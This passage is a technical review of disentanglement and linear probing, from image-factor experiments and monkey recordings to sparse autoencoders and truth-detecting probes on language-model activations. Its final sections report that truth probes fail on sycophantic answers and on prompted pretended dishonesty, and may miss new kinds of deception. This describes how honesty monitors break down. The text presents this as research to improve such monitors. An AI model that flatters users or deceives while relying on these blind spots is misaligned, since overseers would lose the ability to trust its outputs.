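Entanglement grows with the correlation in all three cases, but the effect is large only on 3D Shapes. Standard disentanglement metrics, computed over all factors, did not reveal this entanglement. Of the 180 models trained on the most strongly correlated version of 3D Shapes, even the one with the best DCI score mixed size and viewing angle in two coordinates. An average over six factors can stay high when only one pair is entangled. The mixing matters for fairness because a prediction of one factor from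 such a code may also depend on the other. Träuble and colleagues' unfairness score, based on mutual information, rose with the correlation.

The same model reconstructed images of large objects at small viewing angles surprisingly well, although this combination had essentially zero probability in its training data. Lines of equal size and equal angle formed a grid in the two mixed coordinates, and the codes of these new images extended that grid. A linear probe could plausibly transfer to such codes even though neither coordinate represents a single factor.

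### Repairs with labels or pairs of images

One of Träuble and colleagues' two remedies is a linear probe. They fitted a linear regression to predict the two correlated factors from the two mixed coordinates, then replaced the coordinates with its predictions. On 3D Shapes with σ = 0.2, fitting the regression on 100 labelled images reduced the entanglement score from 0.38 to 0.17, and using 10,000 reduced it only to 0.15. The repair works because the factors were already linearly decodable. It fails when the mixture is spread over more than two coordinates or when a factor has no natural order, as with colour categories. A non-linear network sometimes helped in those cases.

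The second remedy is to train the encoder with weak supervision. The model receives pairs of images that differ in one factor, but the training data doesn't identify that factor or label any factor values. For each pair, the method estimates which coordinates have changed and forces the others to agree. The resulting codes were much better disentangled, and many achieved a perfect DCI score even when the factors were strongly correlated.

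All the pairs preserved the correlation, so when size changed, it stayed within the narrow range that the viewing angle allowed. A small change is enough because it still shows the direction in which size varies while everything else stays fixed. Single images do not provide this information. Even for independent factors, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* proves that every disentangled model has an entangled counterpart that produces the same distribution of images. When factors are correlated, the disentangled model fits the data worse than an entangled one under Träuble and colleagues' assumptions.

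The difficulty remains even with full labels. *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (2021) finds that, in codes with a separate subspace for each attribute, ordinary supervised training does not keep the subspaces separate when the attributes are correlated and the data are noisy. The noisy coordinate above suggests why. When A is hard to see, B is a useful clue to it, so an encoder can predict A more accurately by putting information about B into A's subspace.

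Minimising the mutual information between subspaces is too strict. If A and B agree 90% of the time, exact codes for them share 0.53 bits, and removing that overlap means discarding information about at least one attribute. The paper instead minimises conditional mutual information, which allows the subspaces to share the information that the attributes share. Exact codes meet this criterion because, once A is known, an exact code for A gives no further information about B, whereas a subspace for A that also encodes extra information about B fails it. Codes trained this way remained accurate when the correlation changed.

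### Training on some combinations and testing on others

A direct way to test whether a probe relies on a correlated factor is to train it on data where that factor does not vary. In the opening example, this means training the probe for A only on images without B, then testing it on images with B. The code that stores only B is constant across the training set, so the probe learns nothing and scores 50%.

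Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, made this into a general measure. They call each combination of factor values a condition, and each division of the conditions into two equal groups a balanced dichotomy. Three quantities describe how a code arranges the conditions:

- Cross-condition generalisation performance (CCGP) is the accuracy of a linear classifier trained on some conditions from each side of a dichotomy and tested on the rest, averaged over the possible choices of training conditions.
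- The parallelism score measures whether a variable changes the code in the same direction everywhere. It pairs each condition on one side with one on the other, draws a vector across each pair, and averages the cosines of the angles between these vectors. The score is the highest average over all pairings.
- Shattering dimensionality is the ordinary decoding accuracy of a linear classifier, averaged over all balanced dichotomies.

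Two binary factors give four conditions. *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* uses red and blue triangles and circles as an example. A is the shape and B is the colour, each coded as 0 or 1. There are three balanced dichotomies: shape, colour, and whether A and B are equal, which is known as exclusive or (XOR). The table compares four codes with three coordinates each.

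| Code for (A, B) = (0,0), (1,0), (0,1), (1,1) | Accuracy for A and for B | Shattering dimensionality | Parallelism score for A | Accuracy for A, trained at B = 0, tested at B = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square: (0,0,0), (1,0,0), (0,1,0), (1,1,0) | 100% | at most 92% | 1 | 100% |
| Parallelogram: (0,0,0), (1,0,0), (2,1,0), (3,1,0) | 100% | at most 92% | 1 | 50% |
| Regular tetrahedron: (0,0,0), (1,1,0), (1,0,1), (0,1,1) | 100% | 100% | 0 | 50% |
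| Skewed tetrahedron: (0,0,0), (1,0,0), (1,1,0), (0,1,1) | 100% | 100% | −0.71 | 0% |

An ordinary probe decodes shape and colour perfectly from all four codes. On the square, a probe trained at B = 0 puts its boundary halfway between the two training points, at 0.5 on the first coordinate, and this boundary also separates the other two corners. The same geometry prevents a linear classifier from decoding XOR, which pairs opposite corners. The classifier gets at most three of the four corners right, which limits shattering dimensionality to (100 + 100 + 75)/3, or about 92%.

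The four points of each tetrahedron are in general position, so every dichotomy is linearly separable, but the direction of A at B = 0 need not be related to its direction at B = 1. In the regular tetrahedron, the two directions are perpendicular, and the test points lie exactly on the boundary. In the skewed one, the two directions are largely opposite, and the probe gets both test points wrong.

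The parallelogram shows why a high parallelism score is not enough. Changing A moves the code in the same direction at either value of B, but changing B moves it even further along that direction. A probe trained at B = 0 cannot learn to correct for this, so it puts both test points on the same side. Bernardi and colleagues mention this case and one where the test conditions lie much closer together than the training conditions. They also note that uneven noise can tilt the probe.

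The parallelogram is an affine map of the square, so ordinary accuracy cannot distinguish the two, but the transfer test can. The transfer test does not check axis alignment, however, because rotating a code does not change its score. For example, the white square's (x, y) code would score the same after a 45-degree rotation.

CCGP also depends on which conditions the probe trains on. If the probe for A trains on two diagonally opposite corners of the square, the other two lie on its decision boundary, so it classifies them at chance. Averaging over every choice of one training condition per side would therefore give even the square a CCGP of only 75%. With eight conditions, Bernardi and colleagues trained on three from each side and tested on the remaining two. If three binary factors form a cube, the probe generalizes perfectly for all 16 such choices.

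Good transfer and high shattering dimensionality can coexist. Lifting one corner of the square slightly out of the plane makes XOR linearly separable, provided the noise is small, and barely affects transfer for shape and colour.

### Recordings from monkeys

Bernardi and colleagues applied these measures to neurons in two monkeys. In each trial, a monkey saw one of four familiar patterns and had to either release a button or keep holding it. Correct responses to two of the patterns earned a reward. After 50 to 70 trials, the rules changed without warning, and the correct action for every pattern switched. The two sets of rules are the contexts. After seeing one or more patterns under the new rules, the monkeys did better than chance on patterns they had not yet seen since the switch, which suggests they inferred the change of context.

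Four patterns in two contexts give eight conditions and 35 balanced dichotomies, three of which correspond to context, reward and action. The team recorded 1,378 neurons: 629 in the hippocampus, 414 in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex (DLPFC) and 335 in the anterior cingulate cortex (ACC). They analysed one 900-millisecond period that ended just before the neurons could respond to the new pattern, and another that began when the response began. In the earlier period, context, reward and action refer to the previous trial.

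| Period | Shattering dimensionality | Variables that transferred |
|---|---|---|
| Before the response to the pattern | 0.70 to 0.75 | Context and reward in all three areas; action in DLPFC and ACC only |
| After the pattern appeared | 0.88 to 0.89 | Reward and action in all three areas; context in the hippocampus, very weakly in ACC, not in DLPFC |

Most dichotomies were decodable in every area, including many that have no meaning in the task. In the earlier period, action was decodable in the hippocampus but did not transfer. The contrast was clearest for context, where ordinary decoding accuracy was about 0.9 both in ACC before the response and in DLPFC after the pattern appeared. CCGP was about 0.8 in ACC but at chance in DLPFC.

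CCGP for context was also lower when the monkeys made mistakes, by 0.11 in the hippocampus and 0.07 in the other two areas. Ordinary accuracy fell by 0.05 to 0.07, nearly as much as CCGP in two of the areas, but its uncertainty was about three times as large and the drop was not significant. Bernardi and colleagues contrast the two results, but the recordings are better evidence that CCGP is linked to behaviour than that ordinary accuracy is not.

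Bernardi and colleagues gave a cleaner demonstration with an artificial network, which they trained to report whether a handwritten digit from 1 to 8 was odd or even and whether it was greater than 4. A linear classifier on the last hidden layer could decode all 35 dichotomies of the digits, with an average accuracy of 0.96. Only the two dichotomies that the network had learned to report, which ordinary accuracy could not have identified, transferred better than in a control with randomly placed conditions.

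Later recording studies use the same test. In *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, neurons selective for context in one of two sets of coloured stimuli tended at the start of learning not to be selective for it in the other. By the end, classifiers for context transferred reliably between the sets. In *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position*, people played a game in which they chased prey. A classifier trained to tell from neural activity whether the player was on the left or right of the screen identified the side of the prey being chased with an accuracy of 0.73, and that of the prey not being chased with an accuracy of 0.32. The second figure is well below chance, so the classifier was systematically wrong, as on the skewed tetrahedron. The activity represented that prey's side, but along a reversed direction.

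### Combinations the encoder has not seen

The monkeys had practised all eight conditions, so the test conditions were new only to the classifier. Withholding combinations from the encoder as well makes the test harder and a failure more difficult to interpret. The probe may fail because the encoder assigns the wrong code to an unfamiliar image, even if its codes for familiar images are perfectly disentangled.

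In *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*, Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) tested 17 approaches, from unsupervised VAEs to fully supervised and pretrained networks. The test images contained new combinations of familiar factor values, values between those seen in training, or values beyond the training range, such as large objects after training on small and medium ones. All the approaches struggled, whatever their architecture or supervision, and did worse on more realistic images. But when only one factor was outside its training range, predictions of the other factors stayed fairly accurate.

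Schott and colleagues predicted the factors with a small non-linear read-out network and retrained the pretrained networks in full, so these results do not measure linear probes on frozen codes. To test whether the read-out caused the failures, they gave it the true factor values instead of a learned code. It reached an R² above 0.99 on the test data, so it could handle new values when the code was right. This suggests that the encoders were the main cause.

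Disentanglement does not seem to protect against this. Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, concluded that disentangled codes are not sufficient for the more difficult forms of generalisation. VAEs with highly disentangled codes generalised when training omitted a single combination of all the factors, but failed when it omitted a whole range of combinations, such as every square on the right-hand side of the image, at any size and orientation. According to the paper's slides, disentangled models did no better in these settings than entangled ones.

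A bad reconstruction can come from either the encoder or the decoder, so Montero, Bowers and colleagues (2022) examined the codes in a follow-up, *Lost in Latent Space*. They trained models to combine properties of two images, which produced highly disentangled codes. The training data excluded squares on the right of dSprites images, pill shapes in the second half of the colour range of 3D Shapes, and cylinders in the upper half of MPI3D's vertical axis. The encoders put these withheld images in the wrong part of the latent space, shifted towards combinations from the training data. A square on the right was typically reconstructed as another shape in the correct position. The shifts were smaller on MPI3D.

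Encoders trained without a decoder failed in the same way. Montero and colleagues trained them to output the true factor values directly, so the code was axis-aligned by construction. The encoders still misplaced the withheld combinations.

Success also depended on how the two factors affect the image. The models succeeded with unseen combinations of floor and wall colour, which affect separate pixels. Montero and colleagues argue that shape and position are harder because they jointly determine the same pixels, so an encoder has to learn how they interact. This may help reconcile their failures with Träuble and colleagues' success on size and viewing angle. Changing the viewing angle also moves the walls, so an encoder can partly infer the angle from pixels that do not depend on the object's size.

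### Telling encoder failure from probe failure

An experimenter can distinguish the two failures by freezing the encoder and training a second probe on all combinations, including those withheld from the first. The experimenter then tests both probes on new images of the withheld combinations.

| Probe trained on some combinations | Probe trained on all combinations | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
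| High | High | The factor's direction transfers |
| Low | High | The code holds the factor, but the first probe's boundary does not carry over |
| Low | Low | The encoder loses the factor on these images or represents it non-linearly |

In the last case, a non-linear probe trained on all combinations can distinguish between the two possibilities. The middle row needs one more check if the encoder has not seen the withheld combinations either, because a misplaced code can still be distinctive enough for a new probe to classify correctly. This check compares the original encoder with one trained on all combinations. If a restricted probe transfers on the second encoder's codes but not on the original's, the cause is the original encoder's response to unfamiliar images.

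The position of the codes can be checked without any probe. If two factors act on a code independently and additively, as on the square, the average code for the unseen combination should be

c(1,1) = c(1,0) + c(0,1) − c(0,0).

A large gap between this prediction and the average code of real images with both properties means the pattern learned from the other three combinations does not extend to the fourth. If the gap is small for an encoder that has seen all four combinations and large for one that has seen only three, the second encoder has misplaced the images with the unseen combination. The parallelogram also satisfies the equation, so a probe trained at one value of B can fail even when every code is where it should be.

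## Probes on language-model activations

At every layer, a language model computes an activation vector for each token (a word or part of a word). Researchers use these vectors as latent codes and train linear probes on them as they do for images, but most of the checks described so far become harder. Unlike dSprites, ordinary text has no complete list of factors, so researchers label one concept at a time, such as whether a review is favourable, and work with whatever combinations of concepts occur in the text. The codes are also long, with 512 coordinates in Pythia-70M (a small open model), 2,304 in Google's Gemma-2-2B and 4,096 in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Even so, a model probably has to represent far more concepts than its codes have coordinates.

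### Linear encoding and linear recovery

According to the linear representation hypothesis, an activation vector is a sum of fixed directions, one per concept, each weighted by the concept's strength in the text. Many researchers also take the hypothesis to mean that a linear probe can recover those strengths from the vector.

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, treat these as separate claims. The first says that the code is

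c = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ,

where zᵢ is the strength of concept i and aᵢ its direction. The second says that every concept has a probe bᵢ for which bᵢ·c is close to zᵢ. Multiplying out gives

bᵢ·c = zᵢ(bᵢ·aᵢ) + Σ zⱼ(bᵢ·aⱼ),

with the sum running over all the other concepts. That sum is the interference, and it has to be small.

Linear probes can separate concepts whose directions are not at right angles. Suppose "cat" has the direction (1, 0) and "happy" has (1, 1), which is 45 degrees away. The probes (1, −1) and (0, 1) recover the strengths of "cat" and "happy" exactly, because each probe is perpendicular to the other concept's direction. But when there are more concepts than dimensions, as in superposition, no set of probes can remove all the interference. Superposition therefore works only if few concepts are present at a time.

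*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a million concepts, of which 100 are active in any one text. A non-linear method needs about 920 dimensions to recover them, and a linear method needs about 20,000. Many language models have around 4,096 dimensions, which is enough for the non-linear method but not the linear one. The figures of 920 and 20,000 come from k ln(m/k) and (k²/ln k) ln(m/k), where m = 1,000,000 is the number of concepts and k = 100 is the number active. The underlying theorems leave constant factors open, so these figures are better read as orders of magnitude.

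The requirement for linear recovery also assumes the worst case. In 4,096 dimensions, two randomly chosen directions of length 1 typically have a dot product of about 1/64, positive or negative. With 100 active concepts of strength 1, the positive and negative contributions to a probe's output mostly cancel, leaving interference of about 10/64, or 0.16. If all 100 pushed the output the same way, the interference would be about 100/64, or 1.6, which is larger than the signal. To rule out errors on every such combination, the number of dimensions must grow roughly with k². *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) proves that for a typical text, growth in proportion to k is enough, apart from a factor that depends on the logarithm of m.

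In this random model, even 4,096 dimensions are enough to probe for a single concept. If an output above 0.5 counts as "present", interference causes an error only about 0.07% of the time, so the probe would be 99.9% accurate on a balanced test set. But running a million such probes on a text that contains 100 of the concepts would produce nearly 700 false positives. High accuracy on one concept therefore doesn't show that linear probes can recover all the concepts in a text together.

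### A perfect probe that fails on a new combination

Barin-Pacela and colleagues point out that under superposition, a boundary that is linear in the concepts can become non-linear in the activations. In a small example, three concepts have the directions a₁ = (0.5, −0.5), a₂ = (1, 0) and a₃ = (0, 1). At most two are present at once, and the probe has to detect concept 1.

| Concepts present | Code | In the probe's training data? |
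|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | Yes |
| 2 | (1, 0) | Yes |
| 3 | (0, 1) | Yes |
| 2 and 3 | (1, 1) | Yes |
| 1 | (0.5, −0.5) | Yes |
| 1 and 2 | (1.5, −0.5) | Yes |
| 1 and 3 | (0.5, 0.5) | No |

A probe that predicts "present" whenever the second coordinate is below −0.25 correctly classifies all six training combinations. It misclassifies the seventh, whose code lies at the centre of the square formed by the four codes without concept 1. Adding the seventh combination to the training data would not help, because no straight line can separate the centre of a square from all four corners. A non-linear classifier can still recover the concept, because all seven codes are different. This problem could not arise if the three concepts had independent directions in a three-dimensional code.

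### Sparse autoencoders and sparse coding

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to turn an activation vector into a longer code in which each concept has its own coordinate. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, describe the standard design, which computes

h = ReLU(W_E c + b_E) and ĉ = W_D h + b_D,

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the reconstruction error ‖c − ĉ‖² plus a penalty on the sum of the values in h, which keeps most of them at zero. The coordinates of h are the SAE's features, and there are often tens of thousands of them. Each column of W_D is the direction that one feature adds to the reconstruction. Together the columns form the dictionary.

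Training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) uses no concept labels, so researchers have to work out afterwards what each feature responds to. The encoder computes each feature from one weighted sum and a threshold, much as a linear probe does. Vompa notes that standard SAEs therefore have the same limits as linear decoding.

Sparse coding is a non-linear alternative. For each new activation vector, it searches for a code h that reproduces the vector from the dictionary with few active features. Barin-Pacela and colleagues searched with FISTA, an algorithm that improves its estimate of h over many small steps. They compared sparse coding with linear probes and SAEs on artificial activations, which they made by mixing between 50 and 10,000 concepts into fewer dimensions. They withheld some combinations of concepts from training.

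When FISTA used the true dictionary, a classifier trained on its codes was about 97% accurate on the withheld combinations, however many concepts there were. With a dictionary learned from the data, accuracy was 92% for up to 500 concepts, against 83% for a linear probe on the activations. With many more concepts, accuracy with the learned dictionary fell below the linear probe's. SAE features had no consistent advantage over the activations at any size. Running FISTA with an SAE's own dictionary barely improved recovery of the concepts, so the main problem was the directions the SAE had learned.

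Barin-Pacela and colleagues then tried the methods on two real models. They trained classifiers for eight text datasets, including ones on people's professions, product reviews and news topics. The table gives average accuracy.

| Model | Linear probe on activations | SAE features | Sparse coding, learned dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 92.21% | 92.21% | 92.38% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 95.62% | 94.63% | 95.79% |

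On Gemma-2-2B, sparse coding beat the SAE on all eight datasets and the linear probe on six. Its average lead over the probe was 0.17 percentage points in both models. The test texts contained no deliberately withheld combinations of concepts, because no public natural-language benchmark with known concepts provides them. The results show that sparse coding is practical with 16,384 features, but the evidence that superposition makes probes fail on new combinations comes entirely from the artificial data.

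### Sparse probing as a score for autoencoders

A k-sparse probe is a linear probe that may use only k features. The experimenter picks the k features whose average activation differs most between texts with and without a concept, then trains the probe on those. SAEBench includes k-sparse probing among its eight measures and concentrates on k = 1. The accuracy of a one-feature probe, unlike that of a full linear probe, depends on the choice of axes, so it provides some evidence of compactness.

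Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 sparse autoencoders (SAEs) of seven designs and found that their sparse probing scores fell within a narrow range, so the score distinguishes poorly between SAEs. All the SAEs did clearly better than sparse probes on the model's own coordinates, which scored 0.65 at the layer tested in Gemma-2-2B. SAEs thus concentrate concepts in fewer coordinates than the original activations do. The score does not measure whether those coordinates also respond to other concepts. A feature that is active for both medical and legal texts can score perfectly on "medical" if the test set contains no legal texts.

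SAEBench has separate tests for disentanglement, which change features and look for side effects:

- RAVEL replaces some of the feature values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". Ideally, the language model then places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language.
- Spurious correlation removal starts with a probe that has learned to use gender as a clue to profession. Setting the features for gender to zero should make the probe more accurate about profession.
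- Targeted probe perturbation sets the features for one class to zero. The probe for that class should get worse, while the probes for other classes should be unaffected.

When more than 200 features were active at a time, the basic ReLU design had the best one-feature probing scores, but every other design beat it on the three disentanglement tests. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn features at several levels of detail, usually did best on those tests, although they reconstructed the activations slightly less well than some other designs. Choosing an SAE by sparse probing could therefore mean choosing one that separates concepts badly.

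### When probes on raw activations win

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a much broader comparison, using 113 binary classification datasets and activations from Gemma-2-9B. They compared a group of methods that used the raw activations with a larger group that also included sparse probes on SAE features. For each dataset, they selected a method from each group by validation score and measured its AUROC on test data. With plenty of balanced data, they selected an SAE probe from the larger group for 14 datasets, but average performance was slightly lower than with the raw-activation methods alone. Adding SAE probes didn't help when data was scarce or classes were unbalanced either, and with mislabelled examples an SAE probe did no better than logistic regression on the raw activations.

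This result is weaker evidence about disentanglement than it may seem. An SAE computes its features from the activations, so it cannot add information, and its imperfect reconstructions show that it loses some. A probe on raw activations can use any direction, including one that mixes many concepts, so it could beat a sparse probe even if every SAE feature represented exactly one concept. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that even a model's true concepts might offer only a small advantage as inputs to a probe.

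The result for scarce data is more informative. In the lasso simulation by Lachapelle and colleagues, a code with the factors on separate coordinates needed fewer training examples than a rotated one. If SAE features matched the labelled concepts, one would expect them to have a similar advantage. They showed none, which suggests that many features do not match the concepts in these datasets, though they might represent unlabelled concepts.

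In a task to detect the phrase "living room", a single SAE feature had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 on French translations. Kantamneni and colleagues tried the phrase in 15 other languages and found that the feature was most active in English and not active at all in French. The feature represented something narrower than the concept of a living room, which could not be detected by testing on English sentences alone.

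Another feature distinguished text by ChatGPT from human writing with an AUROC of 0.82. It responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation, which separated the two classes because the AI texts in that dataset more often ended with a full stop and the human ones with a space. Kantamneni and colleagues noticed this quirk of the dataset through the SAE, but they later found that an ordinary probe on raw activations also responded most strongly to punctuation.

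### Four known concepts

To measure several concepts at once, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, generated 382,459 training sentences from a grammar. Each sentence has four labels:

- voice: active or passive
- tense: present or past
- sentiment: positive, neutral or negative
- domain: news, science, fantasy or other

Mueller and colleagues used activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B on sentences that vary in voice, tense, sentiment and topic. For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is in the active voice and present tense, has positive sentiment, and is about science. They varied the correlation between positive sentiment and science from 0 to 1 in the training data, but kept all the concepts independent in the test sentences.

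The researchers first measured how well they could isolate each concept. They correlated the concept with the output of a linear probe trained for it, or with the single SAE feature that had correlated best with it in training, and averaged the results in a version of the MCC. Probes scored highest until the correlation in the training data exceeded 0.9, although their scores were stable only up to 0.5 and then declined. The most stable method was an SAE trained on differences between the activations of two sentences. Its score held steady even at a correlation of 1, but it generally scored well below the probes, which had the benefit of labels.

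The DCI-ES scores helped explain why SAEs did worse. Every type of SAE scored high on disentanglement, informativeness and explicitness, but low on completeness. Most features responded to only one concept, but each concept was spread over many features. Sparse probes of increasing size also showed this spread, since their accuracy generally levelled off only at about 10 features.

### Steering as a test of independence

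If a feature responds to only one concept, changing that feature should affect only that concept. Mueller and colleagues tested this by steering, which means changing an activation while the model runs and observing the effect. For each concept value, such as "past tense", they took the feature that correlated best with it and set it to five times its highest activation in the training data. They then used probes on the model's last layer to measure how the log-odds of every concept value changed.

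The selectivity score is the size of the change in the target value divided by the total size of the changes in the values of all other concepts. There are eleven values, so an edit that affected all of them equally would score between 0.11 and 0.14. The table gives the average score for three types of SAE. In each cell, the first number is for SAEs trained with a correlation of 0.1 between the two concepts, and the second is for a correlation of 0.9.

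| SAE | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.29 / 0.31 | 0.25 / 0.29 |
| Top-K | 0.84 / 0.53 | 0.45 / 0.67 |
| Trained on differences | 0.29 / 0.50 | 0.37 / 0.36 |

Steering increased the log-odds of the target and was more selective than an indiscriminate edit, but the combined side effects were usually larger than the intended effect. A score of 0.29 means they were more than three times as large. Even the most selective feature in any of these SAEs scored 1.29, which means its side effects added up to 78% of the intended change. These side effects occurred despite high DCI disentanglement scores.

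Mueller and colleagues also steered two features at once. The combined effect was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects (R² of at least 0.98), so interactions between features cannot explain the side effects. But effects can be additive without being selective. In a purely linear model, steering along a direction a changes the output of a probe b by an amount proportional to b·a, so the effects of two directions always add up, even if each direction changes every concept.

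One possible explanation is that detecting a concept is different from changing it, as was also the case in face editing. The encoder's weights determine when a feature is active, but steering uses the feature's direction in the dictionary, which may overlap with the probes for other concepts. Mueller and colleagues cite evidence from Arad, Mueller and Belinkov that the features that detect a concept in the input are mostly different from those that control it in the output. The strength of the edit may also matter. Setting a feature to five times its usual maximum could produce activations unlike any that occur naturally, and the model and the final probes may not behave normally on them.

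### Does truth have one direction?

Some of the most closely studied probes classify statements as true or false from a model's activations. In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Marks and Tegmark found evidence that sufficiently large language models represent truth linearly. A linear truth direction would be useful for detecting falsehoods, but only if it works on statements unlike those used to find it.

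Levinstein and Herrmann raised an early doubt when they found that Azaria and Mitchell's classifiers for recognising true statements failed on negated versions of the same statements. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) help explain this failure in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*. They trained a separate linear probe at each layer of Llama-3.1-8B on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested the probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia".

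The probes were almost perfect on statements without "not" from the fourth layer on. But between the fourth and tenth layers, their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0, so they ranked almost all the false statements above the true ones. A direction that tracks whether the city and country match would produce this pattern, since a match makes "is in" true but "is not in" false. The probes transferred well to negated statements in the middle layers. A test using only statements without "not" would have given an early layer and a middle layer similar scores.

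Even in later layers, a probe's success depends on the task. Linear probes could detect the truth of simple facts in early or middle layers, but could detect correct arithmetic only in much later ones. Probes also transferred less well as statements required more steps to check. Instructing the model to judge whether a statement was correct changed the direction the probe found, and could improve transfer between simple factual tasks.

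Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) present stronger evidence for a shared direction in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They collected true and false statements of five types: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds and ethical judgements. In the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.3, linear probes trained on any one type transferred well to the others. The probes largely failed in two further settings, with an AUROC of around 0.55. In one, the model changed its answer to agree with the user (sycophancy). In the other, the prompt asked the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement went against what the user expected.

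A probe trained on all these datasets together did well on each one. Ying and colleagues conclude that the activations contain a general truth direction as well as specific ones, and that training on a single dataset may miss the general one. But a joint probe could instead combine several specific directions. Suppose one direction separates true from false factual statements and does not vary among sycophantic answers, while another does the reverse. Their sum would work on both datasets without representing anything the datasets have in common. Ying and colleagues consider this possibility, and warn that even a broadly trained probe may miss new kinds of deception.

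The steering results also give some reason for caution, because the direction that predicted truth across many datasets was not the most useful for changing the model's behaviour. In a smaller Llama model, most of the specific directions slightly increased the model's preference for correct answers over incorrect ones, while the general direction slightly reduced it. The test used only factual questions, however, which favours directions found on factual data.

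Ying and colleagues could predict almost exactly how well a probe would transfer. For a probe w₁ from one dataset and a probe w₂ trained on the test dataset, they computed

w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √[(w₁ᵀΣw₁)(w₂ᵀΣw₂)],

where Σ is the covariance of the test activations. Across pairs of datasets, this quantity predicted the AUROC with an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine between the probes. It equals the correlation between the two probes' outputs on the test data, so its success is not very surprising. The ordinary cosine also counts thousands of directions in which the activations barely vary and which hardly affect either probe's predictions. Two truth probes can therefore be nearly at right angles and still agree about most statements.

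### Transfer between question-answering datasets

More recent work tests probes on a model's own answers, where probes can rely on other shortcuts. For example, wrong answers may be longer or worded differently from correct ones, and these patterns can change from one dataset to the next. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (Bhandari, M R and colleagues, 2026) adds the word "True" or "False" after each answer and trains the probe to predict whether that word is right. Every kind of answer appears equally often with each label, so an answer's length or style alone cannot predict the label.

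Small non-linear probes were trained on TriviaQA, then applied unchanged to two other question sets, HaluEval and PopQA. The table gives the AUROC for the new labels first and for ordinary correct-or-incorrect labels second.

| Model | TriviaQA | HaluEval | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.76 / 0.77 | 0.74 / 0.65 | 0.65 / 0.54 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.69 / 0.75 | 0.71 / 0.69 | 0.68 / 0.64 |
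| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.73 / 0.62 | 0.68 / 0.61 | 0.57 / 0.59 |

For Gemma and Llama, probes trained on the ordinary labels scored higher on TriviaQA but lower on both new datasets, as would be expected if they had relied on quirks of TriviaQA. The comparison is imperfect because these probes used the activations at the end of the answer, while the others used those at the added word. The scores on the new datasets are also modest, with a maximum of 0.74.

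Bhandari and colleagues also trained linear probes with the new labels. The non-linear probes beat the linear ones in five of the six tests on new datasets, which they take as evidence that a single linear direction misses part of the signal about correctness. The gap could also be due to how the labels are defined. A label is positive when a correct answer comes with "True" or an incorrect one with "False", so it has the same structure as exclusive or. If the activations stored the answer's correctness and the added word on two separate directions, every linear probe would have an AUROC of 0.5 on these labels, while a non-linear probe could be perfect. A linear probe could still read correctness itself without error. The gap may therefore come partly from the labels and be weak evidence about how the model represents correctness.

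Restricting the probe to fewer directions hurt transfer to PopQA much more than results on TriviaQA or transfer to HaluEval. Bhandari and colleagues kept only the leading 64 of the 2,304 directions in Gemma-2-2B's TriviaQA activations and retrained the non-linear probe on them. It retained 85% of its advantage over chance on TriviaQA and 95% on HaluEval, but only 56% on PopQA, which asks about more obscure subjects. With 16 directions, it retained 72% on TriviaQA, but its result on PopQA was no longer significantly better than chance.
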